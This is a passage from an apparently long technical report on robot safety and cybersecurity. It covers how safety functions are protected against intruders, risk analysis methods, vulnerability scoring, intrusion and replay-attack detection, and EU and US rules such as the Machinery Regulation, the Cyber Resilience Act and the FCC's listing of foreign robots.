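Safety and security can also conflict. Karachristou and Clark want only authorised users to have access to a cobot welding cell, including its hardware, but also want operators to be able to carry out emergency procedures quickly. If the stop button required a badge, a cleaner who saw the arm pin someone might be unable to stop it. One of Gleirscher and colleagues' industrial partners uses cobots for arc welding, and the arcs could disrupt wireless identity checks, so even a valid badge might fail.

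The usual solution is to let anyone stop the robot but restrict everything else, including restarting it and changing its settings. Likewise, under the security standard IEC 62443, identity checks should not hinder local emergency action. This means a prankster can halt the line, but that risk is worth accepting.

Access control can serve safety too. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest using it to keep untrained people from running a task and to enforce limits on shift length.

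### Patches and approvals

A security specialist wants to install a patch as soon as it is published, because attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. A safety engineer first wants to know whether the patch changes how the robot stops, which can be hard to find out because the supplier may deliver the patch as a finished program that the customer can't inspect. If the patch alters a safety parameter, Universal Robots' warning applies and the factory has to reassess the whole system.

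Engineers usually keep the safety software separate from the software that handles the network, so that most patches don't affect the safety functions. If a patch does affect them, someone tests and approves the new version before people go back to work beside the robot.

In the meantime, the factory can disconnect the robot, switch off the vulnerable service or put up a temporary fence. The IEC, which sets international electrical standards, calls such substitutes "compensating countermeasures" (IEC, 2013). They are easy to forget once production resumes, so the factory should set a date for the permanent fix.

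### The cost of checking messages

A controller needs time to check who sent each message and whether anyone has altered it. In the earlier separation example, the person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so every millisecond of checking adds to the distance needed between them. A 5-millisecond check adds only 1.3 cm, which hardly matters, but a 50-millisecond check adds 13 cm, which might not fit in a cramped cell.

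Karachristou and Clark say security measures should not compromise a cobot's speed or reaction time. Engineers measure the longest delay a security check can cause and include it in the robot's reaction time. They can also quickly check each message's sender and contents without encrypting the message, since it rarely matters if an outsider learns that a light beam has detected a leg.

Slower security tasks can run on another computer. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that recording too many events might slow critical services or even make them block each other. They also describe an attack detector for robots that took longer and gave more false alarms when looking for unusual behaviour than when looking for known attacks. A detector like that can examine a copy of the messages while the originals go straight to the controller.

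### When stopping is what the attacker wants

Safety engineers normally consider a stationary arm safe, but stopping the arm may be an extortionist's goal. Karachristou and Clark list triggering the emergency stop and the other safety features among the ways to disable a cobot.

Making a robot less ready to stop in order to avoid false stops would be a mistake beside people, because the controller may have only a fraction of a second to react and often can't distinguish a false alarm from a real person. Engineers normally let the robot stop and protect the sensors and connections that could trigger a false stop. They also record what triggered each stop, so that a technician can find the cause before restarting the line. Frequent false stops are themselves a safety problem because they give workers a reason to tape down the safety switch.

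Sometimes stopping is dangerous. An arm that freezes while pressing someone against a machine keeps them trapped, and a humanoid that freezes may fall over. Gleirscher and colleagues caution that the response to a compromised cobot must not be worse than the problem.

According to the guidance for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, operators should therefore define in advance a "fail-secure" state that the system enters if it can't continue normally after a security breach. The right state depends on the system. For a welding cell, it might be a cold torch and a stationary arm that a person can push away by hand. A humanoid might kneel before the power goes off.

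## How can a robot be made both safe and secure?

To make a robot both safe and secure, engineers first work out which of its safety functions an intruder could affect. They can then make some of those functions inaccessible, protect the rest, and watch for signs that somebody has got in. Most of these measures are well understood, but it is hard to estimate how much they reduce the risk of an attack. Software that watches for intruders also raises more false alarms than its accuracy figures suggest.

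### Why failure rates don't predict attacks

Safety engineers rate a hazard by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity. Gleirscher and colleagues write that security ratings instead combine the threat, the attacker's access, and the value of everything that might be lost, including trade secrets and reputation. Since there are no failure statistics for attackers, security teams often rate the risk only as "low", "medium" or "high".

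Even a good estimate of how often attacks happen wouldn't fit the usual safety calculation, because attacks are not random. Suppose a robot has two ways of stopping, and each has a 1% chance of being out of order when somebody needs it. If the faults are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But an intruder can disable both in one step by changing a setting they both rely on, so having two hardly helps against such an attack.

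An intruder can also choose when to cause a fault. If a worker spends 200 hours a year within reach of an arm that runs day and night, a brief fault at a random time has about a 2% chance of happening while the worker is there. An intruder watching through the factory's cameras can wait until the worker is within reach.

Random failures also happen at different times and places. A thousand robots that just meet performance level d may together have almost nine dangerous failures a year, whereas a software flaw may be present in all thousand at once. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes classic machine safety as mostly static over a machine's life and protection against tampering as highly dynamic, because people keep finding new flaws. Failure rates are still the right tool for worn brakes, but for attacks it is more useful to work out what access and knowledge an intruder would need,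 and what would still protect people if the attack succeeded.

### From an intruder to an injury

Several methods for analyzing safety and security together add attackers to an existing safety analysis. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers apply guide words such as "too much" or "too late" to each function of a machine. For a cobot's speed control, they consider what would happen if the arm moved too fast. In the security version, they also consider who could cause this.

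A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through its causes. For example, a robot arm hits an operator if the operator is within reach, the arm is moving and the stop fails. The stop may fail because of a dead sensor, a worn brake or a changed setting. Engineers can add a branch under the changed setting to show what an intruder would need to do to change it. Gleirscher and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind such trees limit them, and that structured methods in general depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

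System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats the robot and its surroundings as a control loop. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous if they were missing, came at the wrong moment or lasted too long, then work out what could cause these errors. This helps them anticipate accidents in which no part breaks. In 2014, William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA to security with STPA-Sec, which includes deliberate interference among the causes.

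The earlier example of a half-second delay shows why this is useful. The sensor and brakes worked, so an analyst looking only for broken parts could easily have missed the danger. With STPA-Sec, the analyst starts from the dangerous command, which lets the arm continue at full speed when a person is too close, and traces it back to late sensor readings. At this stage, the analyst doesn't need to know whether an intruder or an overloaded network delayed the readings, or guess how likely an attack is. Because it leaves out likelihood, the method can produce a long list of problems without showing which to fix first.

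Gleirscher and colleagues describe a framework in which safety and security teams work separately but exchange information at agreed points. In a cobot project, the security team might report how long its message checks take before the safety team sets the separation distance. The teams would also need to talk again whenever someone discovers a new flaw.

### What the standards contribute

IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), is narrower than most security standards because it covers only security problems that could stop a machine from operating safely. It excludes attacks that only spoil parts or halt production. Engineers can therefore start with a short list of safety functions and look for weaknesses anywhere in the machine that affect each one. An annex lists events that should trigger a new assessment.

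IEC TS 63074 does not cover physical bypasses, such as the gate interlock that a worker taped down in an earlier example. A security team that used only this specification could protect every network connection and still miss a bypass like that, so engineers have to use other machinery standards as well.

The countermeasures in IEC TS 63074 come from IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems. IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment that need similar protection, and allows zones to communicate only through controlled connections called conduits. *Security for machine tools* (2023), a guide from the German machine-tool builders' association (VDW), also calls a conduit a "security zone transition".

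Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, according to the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 protects against attackers who use sophisticated methods and know industrial control systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. These levels can't be converted into performance levels, which correspond to failure rates. Insiders also fit the scale poorly, since a technician may know the system as well as a level 4 attacker but have no money or special equipment.

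### Scoring a single flaw

The Robot Security Framework, a procedure that Alias Robotics published in 2018, divides a security assessment into four layers: the physical machine, its networks, its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) and its applications. An assessment usually turns up more flaws than a company can fix at once, so security teams commonly rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws out of 10.

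Version 3 of CVSS had no separate measure of physical injury. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, therefore proposed a robot version, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). For a flaw that affects only the component containing it, the impact is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2 H]

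C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. H, the new safety term, is 0 if there is no danger, 0.15 if the robot could damage its surroundings and 0.35 if it could hurt people. The final score, capped at 10, is this impact plus a figure for how easily an attacker could use the flaw. Danger to people can raise a score by 2.7 points.

One example was a flaw that let outsiders control small educational robots made by Robotis. Its CVSS score was 9.1. Its RVSS score started at 6.4, because an attacker would need to be on a nearby network and get physical access to the robot. It rose to 6.6 because the flaw was more than a year old, and to 7.7 because the robot might damage its surroundings. If the researchers had judged that the robot could hurt people, the RVSS score would have been 9.3.

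The safety term matters most for flaws that CVSS does not count. A fault in the communication software of ROS 2, a widely used set of programs for building robots, scored 0 under CVSS because it had no direct effect on data or availability. It scored 5.9 under RVSS because a robot that relied on the software might hurt somebody.

RVSS is less helpful for ranking the most serious flaws. A flaw in a slow telepresence robot, essentially a video screen on wheels, scored 10, although Mayoral Vilches and colleagues thought the robot posed little danger. A flaw in Universal Robots' arms also scored 10, so a factory could not use the scores alone to decide which to fix first. The weights are also based on judgement rather than injury records. RVSS is probably most useful as a reminder to consider injuries at all, and CVSS has also included an optional safety rating since version 4 came out in 2023.

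### A cobot cell with a remote link

This example uses an imaginary cell, loosely modelled on the spot-welding cell that Gleirscher and colleagues analyse. A cobot carries parts between a welding machine and a table where an operator loads them. A laser scanner measures how far away people are, and a safety controller uses its readings to slow or stop the arm. The supplier can also connect to the robot over a remote maintenance link. The arm is the one from the earlier separation example, which needs 1.09 m of clearance at 1.0 m/s.

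| Interference | Safety function affected | Possible harm | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the supplier's login to raise the arm's speed limit. | Speed and separation monitoring | The arm can't stop in time and hits a person walking up to it. | A switch at the cell keeps the link off until a technician needs it. Only a person at the cell can change safety settings. | A technician may leave the link on or approve a wrong setting. |
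| Someone on the factory network replaces the scanner's readings with old ones. | Detection of people and the protective stop | The arm keeps moving while a person comes too close. | The safety controller checks the origin and age of every reading and stops the arm if one is missing or late. | Someone can still cover or move the scanner. Network faults cause extra stops. |
| An intruder who controls the robot's main controller starts the arm while the operator is loading a part. | Monitored standstill, in which the motors stay on but the arm must not move | The arm crushes the operator's hand against the table. | A separate safety controller detects the movement and cuts the power. | The arm moves a short way first. A flaw in the safety controller could disable the stop. |

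For a rough calculation using the last row, suppose the safety controller takes 0.1 s to react and the arm accelerates as quickly as it brakes, at about 3.3 m/s². The arm would reach 0.33 m/s and travel about 3.3 cm before stopping. That speed is just below the 0.34 m/s limit from the earlier example of a hand lying against a table, so a slightly slower reaction would exceed it. The factory could lower the arm's maximum acceleration or leave more space around the operator's hands.

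Karachristou and Clark recommend checking the whole system again after adding protections, because a protection, such as a camera that recognises authorised workers' faces, can give an intruder a new way in. In the imaginary cell, the remote link's switch should be checked too, since it offers no protection if technicians find it inconvenient and leave it on all week.

### Keeping intruders away from safety functions

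Removing a weakness is better than guarding it. If nobody needs remote maintenance, for example, the factory should remove the remote connection instead of buying a better firewall for it. A test protocol from DGUV (2026), the German accident insurers' association, checks whether a manufacturer has first eliminated weaknesses, then reduced those it can't eliminate, and finally told users how to protect themselves against the rest. Safety engineers use much the same order for hazards.

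Physical limits, such as a weak motor or a fixed steel stop, are still the surest protection where the job allows them, because no message sent to the robot can change them.

A separate safety controller is the next best protection for functions that need electronics. It monitors the arm and can stop the arm even if the main controller gives dangerous commands. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) lists a safety controller with verified security among the ways to prevent hazards, alongside fences and interlocks. According to Motion and Mechatronics, the automation company Pilz also advocates strict separation, which is sound advice even though Pilz sells safety equipment.

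Separating the safety controller from the robot's other controls protects less if an intruder can still reach both through a shared connection. For example, if a technician can reprogram the safety controller and the robot from the same laptop, an intruder who takes over the laptop may be able to change both. DGUV (2019) mentions a chemical plant where attackers took over a safety controller. A factory should therefore give the safety controller its own login and require anyone changing its program to be physically present.

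Network zones keep most intruders away from both controllers. Someone who breaks into the office network, for instance, can't reach the robot unless a conduit allows it. But zones don't stop misuse of a permitted connection, such as the remote maintenance link, which exists so that outsiders can reach the robot. The factory can restrict that link to one supplier, one robot and an agreed time, and block commands that maintenance doesn't require.

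### Checking messages, updates and users

An authenticated message carries a code that the sender calculates with a secret key, which lets the receiver detect whether someone forged or altered the message. An intruder might still record a genuine message and resend it, so each message also needs a number or a timestamp. Authentication doesn't help if the intruder controls the scanner itself, because the scanner's false readings will carry valid codes.

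Robots also need checks between their own programs. Gleirscher and colleagues describe an authentication server for ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2. The server records which programs send or receive each stream of messages and creates separate encryption keys for each stream. An intruder who takes over a camera program should be unable to send commands to the motors.

Signed updates work in a similar way, and properly checked signatures would have stopped the altered updates that Unitree's robots accepted. But a signature doesn't guarantee that an update works. The "goto fail" update was authorised but faulty. Signatures also don't help if somebody adds malicious code before the manufacturer signs the software. Gong and colleagues cite research on a malicious package for SROS2, the tools that protect messages in ROS 2.

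Access roles, which keep operators from editing safety settings, work only if the robot can identify its user. A single login at the start of a shift isn't enough, because a technician may walk away and leave the pendant logged in. Karachristou and Clark's model policy for a welding company has operators wear a smart bracelet. The cobot logs them out if it gets no response from the bracelet for a set time, such as a minute. A minute is still long enough for somebody else to change a setting, so sensitive changes should require a fresh login.

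Gleirscher and colleagues were also investigating whether a cobot could recognise workers by how hard they push it, their eye movements or their heart signals. These would be hard to fake, but they would give an employer intimate information about its staff. The researchers say workers may need to give informed consent. A bracelet seems sufficient for most cells and reveals much less.

Programs need limited permissions too. In a list of threats to cobots, Karachristou and Clark note that add-on apps for Universal Robots' arms ran with unlimited privileges, so a faulty or malicious gripper app could affect much more than the gripper. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a system for ROS that gives each app specific permissions, as on an Android phone. These restrictions don't stop a technician from misusing permission to change the settings, but the factory can require a colleague to approve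 the change.

### Looking for intruders in the robot's traffic

An intrusion detection system looks for signs of an attack that the other protections have missed. Signature-based detection looks for known patterns, such as three failed logins in a row. Specification-based detection flags messages that break the rules of a communication protocol, for example by putting data in a field that should be empty. Anomaly detection learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, so it may catch new attacks. It will miss an attack that resembles normal operation, and it may flag harmless changes.

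Factory network traffic is often regular enough for simple detectors to catch intrusions. *CoFacS* (2025) simulated an entire factory and inserted an extra message into its network. Two detectors monitored the values and timing of the production process, and two others monitored the timing and order of the messages. All four detected the intrusion. However, a single extra message is fairly easy to detect in a regular simulation, and an intruder who alters an existing message may not change the timing at all.

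Walking robots are harder to monitor for attacks because their network traffic changes as they move. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots that people control remotely, reports 97% to 99% accuracy for detectors on general robot and internet-device traffic, but those tests used data with fairly stable patterns. When a robot dog starts to climb stairs or changes its gait, a detector with a fixed baseline for normal traffic will raise more false alarms, while one that adjusts to the change takes longer to detect an attack.

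If an operator makes a robot's attack detector less sensitive while the robot changes gait, someone who knows this can attack at that moment. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* proposes detectors that learn a separate pattern for each gait and type of ground. Researchers also lack labeled recordings of attacks on quadrupeds, so they can't yet train detectors on known examples or properly measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

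Even 99% accuracy can be inadequate for a robot that works all day. A detector that checks network traffic once a second and wrongly flags 1% of harmless samples would raise 864 false alarms in 24 hours. If each alarm stopped the robot, it would stop every 100 seconds on average, and the factory would get little done.

### Comparing the arm with its own readings

An intruder who controls a robot's sensor readings can hide a change in its movement. In a replay attack, the intruder records the joint sensor readings during a normal cycle and plays them back while the arm does something else. Monitoring software that checks only those readings may not detect the change. Independent evidence, such as the robot's electricity consumption or a camera image, can reveal it.

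*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) tested an overhead camera that the robot's controller could not influence. Software estimated the angle of each of the arm's six joints from the video and compared it with the angle the joint sensors reported. The researchers trained the software on ten normal cycles of about 634 video frames each. They then replayed normal readings while the arm moved 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 cm too low, and ran each version three times.

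The system detected even the smallest change, 0.2 cm, and raised frequent alarms almost immediately after the attack began. It could do this because the errors in its estimates were much the same in every cycle, so the software could learn the usual difference at each moment and raise an alarm when the difference was unusual. The errors themselves were large, averaging about two degrees, which shifts the arm by 1.8 cm at half a metre from a joint, or nine times the smallest change. A simpler version that used a neural network and ignored the timing within the cycle was much slower and raised few alarms for small changes.

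False alarms are the main practical problem. Aftabi and colleagues set the system to wrongly flag about 0.5% of normal frames, or roughly three false alarms per cycle. A factory could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping the arm. This would add a short delay, and it would prevent fewer unnecessary stops than the 0.5% rate would imply if errors tend to continue from one frame to the next.

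The method also suits some robots better than others. The researchers tested one type of robot on one repetitive task, and the camera needed a clear view from a fixed position. A cobot's operator may lean over the arm and block that view, and a humanoid rarely repeats a movement exactly. The camera also needs protection, because an intruder who controls both the joint readings and the video could make the two match.

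Faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms. An arm that drifts 2 mm from its path may have a worn joint or an altered setting. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore suggest sharing data between the systems that detect wear and those that detect intruders. They cite Stuxnet, malicious software that made centrifuges wear out faster. A technician who replaces the same joint for the third time in a year should probably check the settings as well.

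### After an alarm

The response to an alarm should depend on what the robot might do next. If the arm moves during a monitored standstill, the safety controller should cut the power immediately, before the cause is known. If an unusual message appears on the maintenance link, the factory may only need to close the link and send a technician to investigate. A 2 mm deviation in a fenced welding cell threatens the product much more than the staff, so the response can wait for a second check.

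In their model policy, Karachristou and Clark tell workers who suspect a computer virus to stop using the cobot, unplug its network cable if possible and report what they saw. To help preserve evidence, workers should not enter commands, close programs or switch the machine off, since switching off a computer can erase traces of an attack. But a worker who has memorised "do not turn off the device" might hesitate while the arm is pinning a colleague. The instructions should begin with the emergency stop and cover preserving evidence only after everybody is clear of the robot.

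## What do standards and laws require?

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a robot for use in a European factory will have to protect its safety functions from foreseeable attacks as well as from faults. The main international robot standard has included security since 2025. The United States has restricted new foreign models but has not set a security test that every robot must pass. Most of these rules apply only to new machines, and several leave out robots that work for the police or among the public.

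### Security enters the robot standard

In 2017, Universal Robots responded to critics by citing its safety certification, which was based on standards that did not explicitly address attackers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 partly corrects this omission. It is the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

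The new edition requires security only where it affects safety. For example, a maker has to protect the setting that limits a robot arm's speed near people, but does not have to prevent someone from copying a welding program.

Part 1 of the standard is for manufacturers. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm can't do a job until somebody adds a gripper and a program. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build the arm into a working cell, and it emphasises risk assessment. If a manufacturer ships an arm with its network services off and an integrator switches one on to connect a camera, the integrator should consider what an intruder could do through that service.

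Roberta Nelson Shea leads the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and is also head of technical compliance at Universal Robots. Manufacturers commonly help write standards because they know the machines. But this means Universal Robots, which once answered its critics by pointing to a certificate, has had a say in what future certification covers.

The United States adopted the previous edition as national standard R15.06, and Canada adopted it as Z434. In February 2025, The Robot Report expected new versions of both later that year. R15.06 is voluntary, and OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but its inspectors can use the standard as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard.

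European standards bodies adopted the new edition of Part 1 without changes. In the EU, if a manufacturer follows an officially listed standard, authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". But the European version of ISO's text links its clauses to the Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new law is about to replace, so a manufacturer can't assume that following the standard will satisfy the new law's security requirements.

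### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The new law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It binds all manufacturers that sell machines in the EU, wherever they are based. Its security requirements are in two sections of Annex III, the list of health and safety requirements.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", covers integrity. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption", such as a memory fault or an intruder changing a speed limit. Hardware that carries signals to such software needs the same protection. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs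 to operate safely.

The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not. Recording both makes sense because a machine often can't distinguish them, for example when an intruder uses the supplier's password.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The requirement applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a manufacturer can justify weaker protection for a slow, padded arm than for a heavy one.

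The main uncertainty is which attacks count as foreseeable. Attacks through default passwords have been documented for years, so a manufacturer could hardly call one unforeseeable, but an attack through a previously unknown flaw is much harder to classify. It is also unclear who counts as a "third party". A factory's own technician may not, but section 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption by anyone, so the manufacturer must still protect the safety settings from a technician with a grudge.

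The European Union also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has commanded it to. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode and be quick to reach, so requiring a password to use it would be hard to justify. If a wireless control loses its connection, this must not create a hazardous situation.

None of this specifies how long a password should be or which encryption to use. A law with such details would soon be out of date, but words like "adequately" leave a lot to judgement. Manufacturers will probably look to IEC 62443 and IEC TS 63074 for the details.

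### Five years of logs

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to keep a log of interventions and installed safety software versions for five years after each upload of that software. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour, such as one that learns, must also record how its safety software makes decisions and keep that data for one year.

These logs could help show whether someone had tampered with a robot before it hurt a worker, which existing injury records can't show. But the logs may not be kept long enough. If a factory last updates an arm's safety software in 2029 and the arm breaks someone's wrist in 2035, the required log may be gone.

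The logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with the requirements, when the authority makes a reasoned request. An injured worker or a union has no right to the logs under this provision and would have to persuade an authority to request them.

### A machine that may fall over

The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, with anchors if necessary. A humanoid robot would have little use if it were anchored, but under the general principles of Annex III, if current technology can't meet a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

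The rules for emergency stops also allow more than a simple power cut. A stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary, so a humanoid could kneel before its motors switch off. The manufacturer still has to decide how much risk of falling is acceptable, and will have little official guidance until ISO finishes its standard for robots that need power to stay upright.

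### The AI rules that moved

The Machinery Regulation's start date appears unchanged. As of 29 May 2026, the only amendment in the official text concerns goods needed in a crisis. The important late change was to the AI Act, which places strict duties on makers of "high-risk" AI systems.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus package removed machinery and its AI safety components from the part of the AI Act that would have applied to them directly. The European Commission has until August 2028, 19 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, to add equivalent safeguards to it.

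Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

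The Machinery Regulation already contains some AI safeguards. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The one-year record might make the forklift's failure easier to explain. However, it is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it is sold, as many AI systems do.

Raposo (2026) criticises the package from the opposite direction, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the package mainly gives the EU more time. The unions' worry seems more pressing for people who work beside robots, because workplaces will keep adding robots while the Commission drafts the rules.

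### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation covers security only as a means to safety. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader because it applies to most products that connect to a device or network and also protects data. Its first duties, which cover reporting, took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026).

A manufacturer must now tell the authorities if it learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. For example, a robot maker must report that criminals are locking its cobots for ransom. After learning of the problem, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must also inform affected users.

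The reporting duty would not have applied to most of the robot flaws that researchers have published. For example, nobody is known to have exploited the severe flaw that Universal Robots announced in May 2026, so a similar flaw would not trigger a report today.

The remaining duties, due to apply from 11 December 2027, would affect robots more. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They will also have to accept reports of flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Under these rules, a lawnmower company could hardly ship every machine with the same login, and Hypershell would find it difficult to keep refusing to deal with vulnerability reports for products sold in the EU.

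A factory arm may work for much longer than five years. The Act ties the support period to how long people can expect to use the product, so an arm should get more than the five-year minimum, but manufacturers and customers may well disagree about how much more.

### The American restriction on foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security or people's safety.

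A panel of government agencies convened by the White House gave the reasons, which the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes. The panel warned that attackers could manipulate a connected robot's data and movements, use it to spy on Americans or take it over remotely. It also objected to depending on foreign suppliers. The FCC can't change the list on its own initiative and must follow such findings.

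In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explains that the restriction only stops new foreign models from getting authorisation. People can keep the robots they own, and shops can still import and sell models the FCC has already authorised. The restriction does not affect purchases by the federal government.

Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives the definition of an advanced robotic device. The robot must move on the ground, work at a distance from its operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. The definition includes humanoids and robot dogs, and may include warehouse vehicles that follow fixed paths. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced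 Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that it also includes many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. The definition excludes fixed factory arms.

The panel could point to real incidents. K&L Gates lists the 2025 reports about Unitree's robots and a flaw from early 2026 that gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. The outsiders could watch through the cameras, listen through the microphones and see maps of people's homes.

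But the restriction depends on where a robot is made, not how secure it is, so it wouldn't stop an American manufacturer from giving all its robots the same password. An American company that builds its robots abroad needs an exemption. A robot built in the United States doesn't if domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A new US-built model with 70% domestic parts would therefore need an exemption in 2029 but not in 2028, even with identical software.

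Only the Department of War can grant exemptions for foreign-produced robots. Applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the restriction. It describes the restriction as mainly a national-security measure but acknowledges that it is also industrial policy, because it gives American manufacturers a protected market. A factory manager should probably not treat an exemption as proof that a robot is secure.

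The restriction could also have made existing robots less secure, because FCC rules generally prohibit changes to equipment on the Covered List, including software changes to models authorised earlier. The agency therefore waived that prohibition for updates that protect consumers on the same day it listed the robots. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows these updates until at least 1 January 2029. Many of today's robots will still be working then, and the agency will have to extend the waiver or write a permanent rule for their owners to keep getting patches.

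Hardware changes need separate permission. The FCC first granted this permission for a robot in October 2026, apparently to Intel. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to avoid disrupting chip production for Intel's customers.

Security researchers may find it harder to test new foreign robots. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the number of these robots a company can import for research and development without authorisation from 4,000 to 40. Forty would be plenty for one laboratory, but researchers who now buy cheap foreign humanoids would have fewer new models to choose from.

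### Police robots and robots among the public

ISO 10218 doesn't cover law enforcement, or service robots and consumer products that the public can approach. It also excludes the dangers of a robot moving around, so it covers the risks of a factory humanoid lifting a box but not the risk of it walking into someone. A wheeled patrol robot without an arm falls outside the standard because it isn't an industrial robot.

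The Machinery Regulation excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". This exclusion depends on what a machine was designed for, so an ordinary robot dog has to meet the same requirements as any other machine, even if a police force buys it. A private company's patrol robot is also covered, even if it does much the same work as a police robot.

The table compares how the rules treat five imaginary robots.

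| Robot | ISO 10218:2025 | EU Machinery Regulation | US restriction on foreign-produced robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cobot bolted to a factory bench | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| New humanoid in a factory | Applies to the arms but not to walking | Applies | Applies |
| New patrol robot in a shopping centre | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| New robot specially built for the police | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies, except to federal purchases |
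| Factory cobot from 2015 | Does not apply | Applies only after a substantial modification | Does not apply |

Other standards fill some of the gaps. The closest match for a robot among the public is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal-care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. But it was not designed for patrol robots, which may approach strangers who want to be left alone, rather than the willing users a servant robot normally approaches. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, but patrol robots don't carry goods.

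ISO 13482 excludes robots for military and public-force use, so it doesn't cover police robots. A police force that wants a safe robot has to write its own requirements into the purchase contract. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence, but that exemption probably doesn't cover ordinary policing. The EU may therefore require the manufacturer of a police robot to protect the robot's software while leaving the safety of bystanders to national rules.

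These gaps matter more as robots take on guard work. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the FCC's action cited the growing use of robots to monitor and secure critical infrastructure. So American officials consider these robots important enough to restrict where they come from, but the main industrial robot standard doesn't cover their work in public places.

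### Robots already at work

ISO 10218:2025 does not apply to robots made before its publication, and the Machinery Regulation applies to machines that companies sell or first put into use from January 2027. A cobot from 2015 can legally stay in use with its original weaknesses, though its owner still has a general duty to provide safe equipment.

A "substantial modification" can bring an older machine under the European Union's new rules. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

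A factory that removes the fence around an old arm and connects a laser scanner to the arm's safety controller has probably made a substantial modification. A security patch from the manufacturer normally isn't one, because the manufacturer planned it. This is helpful because factories would have a strong reason not to install patches if they had to certify the robot again after each one.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers connected products already on the market. If criminals start exploiting a flaw in a ten-year-old cobot, its manufacturer must report this once it finds out. But the Act does not generally require the manufacturer to fix a robot it sold before December 2027, so the owner may learn about the attacks and still have no patch to install.

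## How does a security robot notice that something is wrong?

A security robot compares what its sensors record with a fixed rule, an earlier patrol or a learned model of normal conditions, and alerts a person if something doesn't fit. Some of these methods do well in tests, but incidents are rare on a real site, so most alarms are likely to be false. A robot that keeps moving will also miss most events that last only a few minutes.

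### Wheels, legs and propellers

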